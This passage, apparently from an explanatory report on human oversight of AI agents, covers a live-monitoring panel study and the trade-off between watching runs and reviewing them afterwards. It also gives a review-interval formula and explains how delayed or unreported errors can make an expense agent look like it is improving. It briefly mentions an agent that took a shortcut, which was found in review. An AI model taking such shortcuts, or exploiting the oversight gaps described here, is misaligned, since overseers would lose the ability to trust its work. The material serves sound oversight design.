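| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six people said the panel had helped them notice unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One contrasted this with the ordinary display, where they didn't understand what the agent was building until they saw the finished product.

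The researchers didn't count how many errors people caught or missed, and participants could have a tab open without examining its contents closely. Many participants also said they paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code. They were partly relying on another model's selection from the raw record instead of the record itself, so they could miss whatever the selection left out. Because people could watch the agent in both conditions, the study doesn't compare live monitoring with reviewing finished work.

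The value of watching a run depends on how much time stopping it early would save. Suppose a run takes 76 seconds, one run in ten goes wrong, and the user can undo everything afterwards. Even if she spots every failing run the moment it begins, stopping early saves an average of 7.6 seconds, while watching takes up to 76 seconds of her time. She does better to review the result, unless undoing the work takes far longer than the run. In an hour-long run with the same failure rate, a 30-second look near the start that catches half the failing runs would save almost three minutes on average. If the agent can send money or delete files, she needs to see those actions before they happen, because neither a brief look nor a later review is enough.

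A reviewer can read a finished run in any order, compare the end with the beginning, and take as long as the stakes justify. The fruit-fly researchers described earlier found their agent's shortcut this way.

How often to review depends on how fast an unnoticed fault does damage. If a review always finds the fault and stops it, the total cost of reviews and damage is lowest when:

days between reviews = √(2 × cost of a review / (new faults per day × daily loss from each fault))

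Suppose a review costs the company €50, a new fault such as the currency mistake appears about once in 20 working days, and each fault costs €80 a day until someone finds it. The best interval between reports is √(100 / 4), or five working days, so the officer's Friday report is about right. If each fault cost €2,000 a day, she would need a report every day. The formula works only if she reads the reports, and she is more likely to stop reading a daily report than a weekly one.

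### Results that come back weeks later

An overseer may check an output on time and still not learn for weeks whether she judged it correctly. The learning experiments described earlier gave people feedback straight away or not at all, so they can't show how much people would learn from delayed feedback.

An overseer's opinion of a system may change while she waits for results. In another of Efendić and colleagues' studies, 236 people rated an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches that had not yet been played. One group read that every prediction had come quickly, and the other read that every prediction had come slowly. On the first match, the slow group rated the prediction's quality 0.44 points lower on a 7-point scale. By the last match, the gap had grown to 0.78, as the slow group lost confidence in the algorithm without having seen it make a mistake.

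Late results are also easy to misread. Suppose the expense agent gets 40 of its 1,000 claims wrong every month, and each month half of the errors still hidden come to light through queries from staff, banks or auditors. At the end of September, the officer would see this:

| Claims filed in | Months since filing | Errors known so far |
|---|---|---|
| June | 3 | 35 |
| July | 2 | 30 |
| August | 1 | 20 |
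| September | 0 | 0 |

The agent seems to improve every month, although its error rate hasn't changed. An officer who trusted the trend would check less when she knew least about the recent claims. She can avoid this mistake by comparing batches at the same age. Each batch had 20 known errors one month after filing, which shows no improvement.

If the developer updates the agent in the middle of September, all the errors the overseer learns about that month may come from the old version, so she can learn little from them about whether to trust the new one. She also has to connect each result with what she saw when she approved the claim. Few people will remember in September that a hotel bill from June had a confidence score of 92, so the software should store the score, the summary and her decision with the claim and show them again when the result arrives.

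Some errors are never reported. Employees complain when the agent pays them too little, but are less likely to report that it paid them twice. Waiting longer doesn't fix this, because the unreported errors differ from the reported ones. A random audit sample avoids both the delay and the missing reports, since the officer can check it within days and it includes claims that nobody would have complained about. The best time to draw one is just after an update, when the results still coming in are about the version of the agent it replaced.
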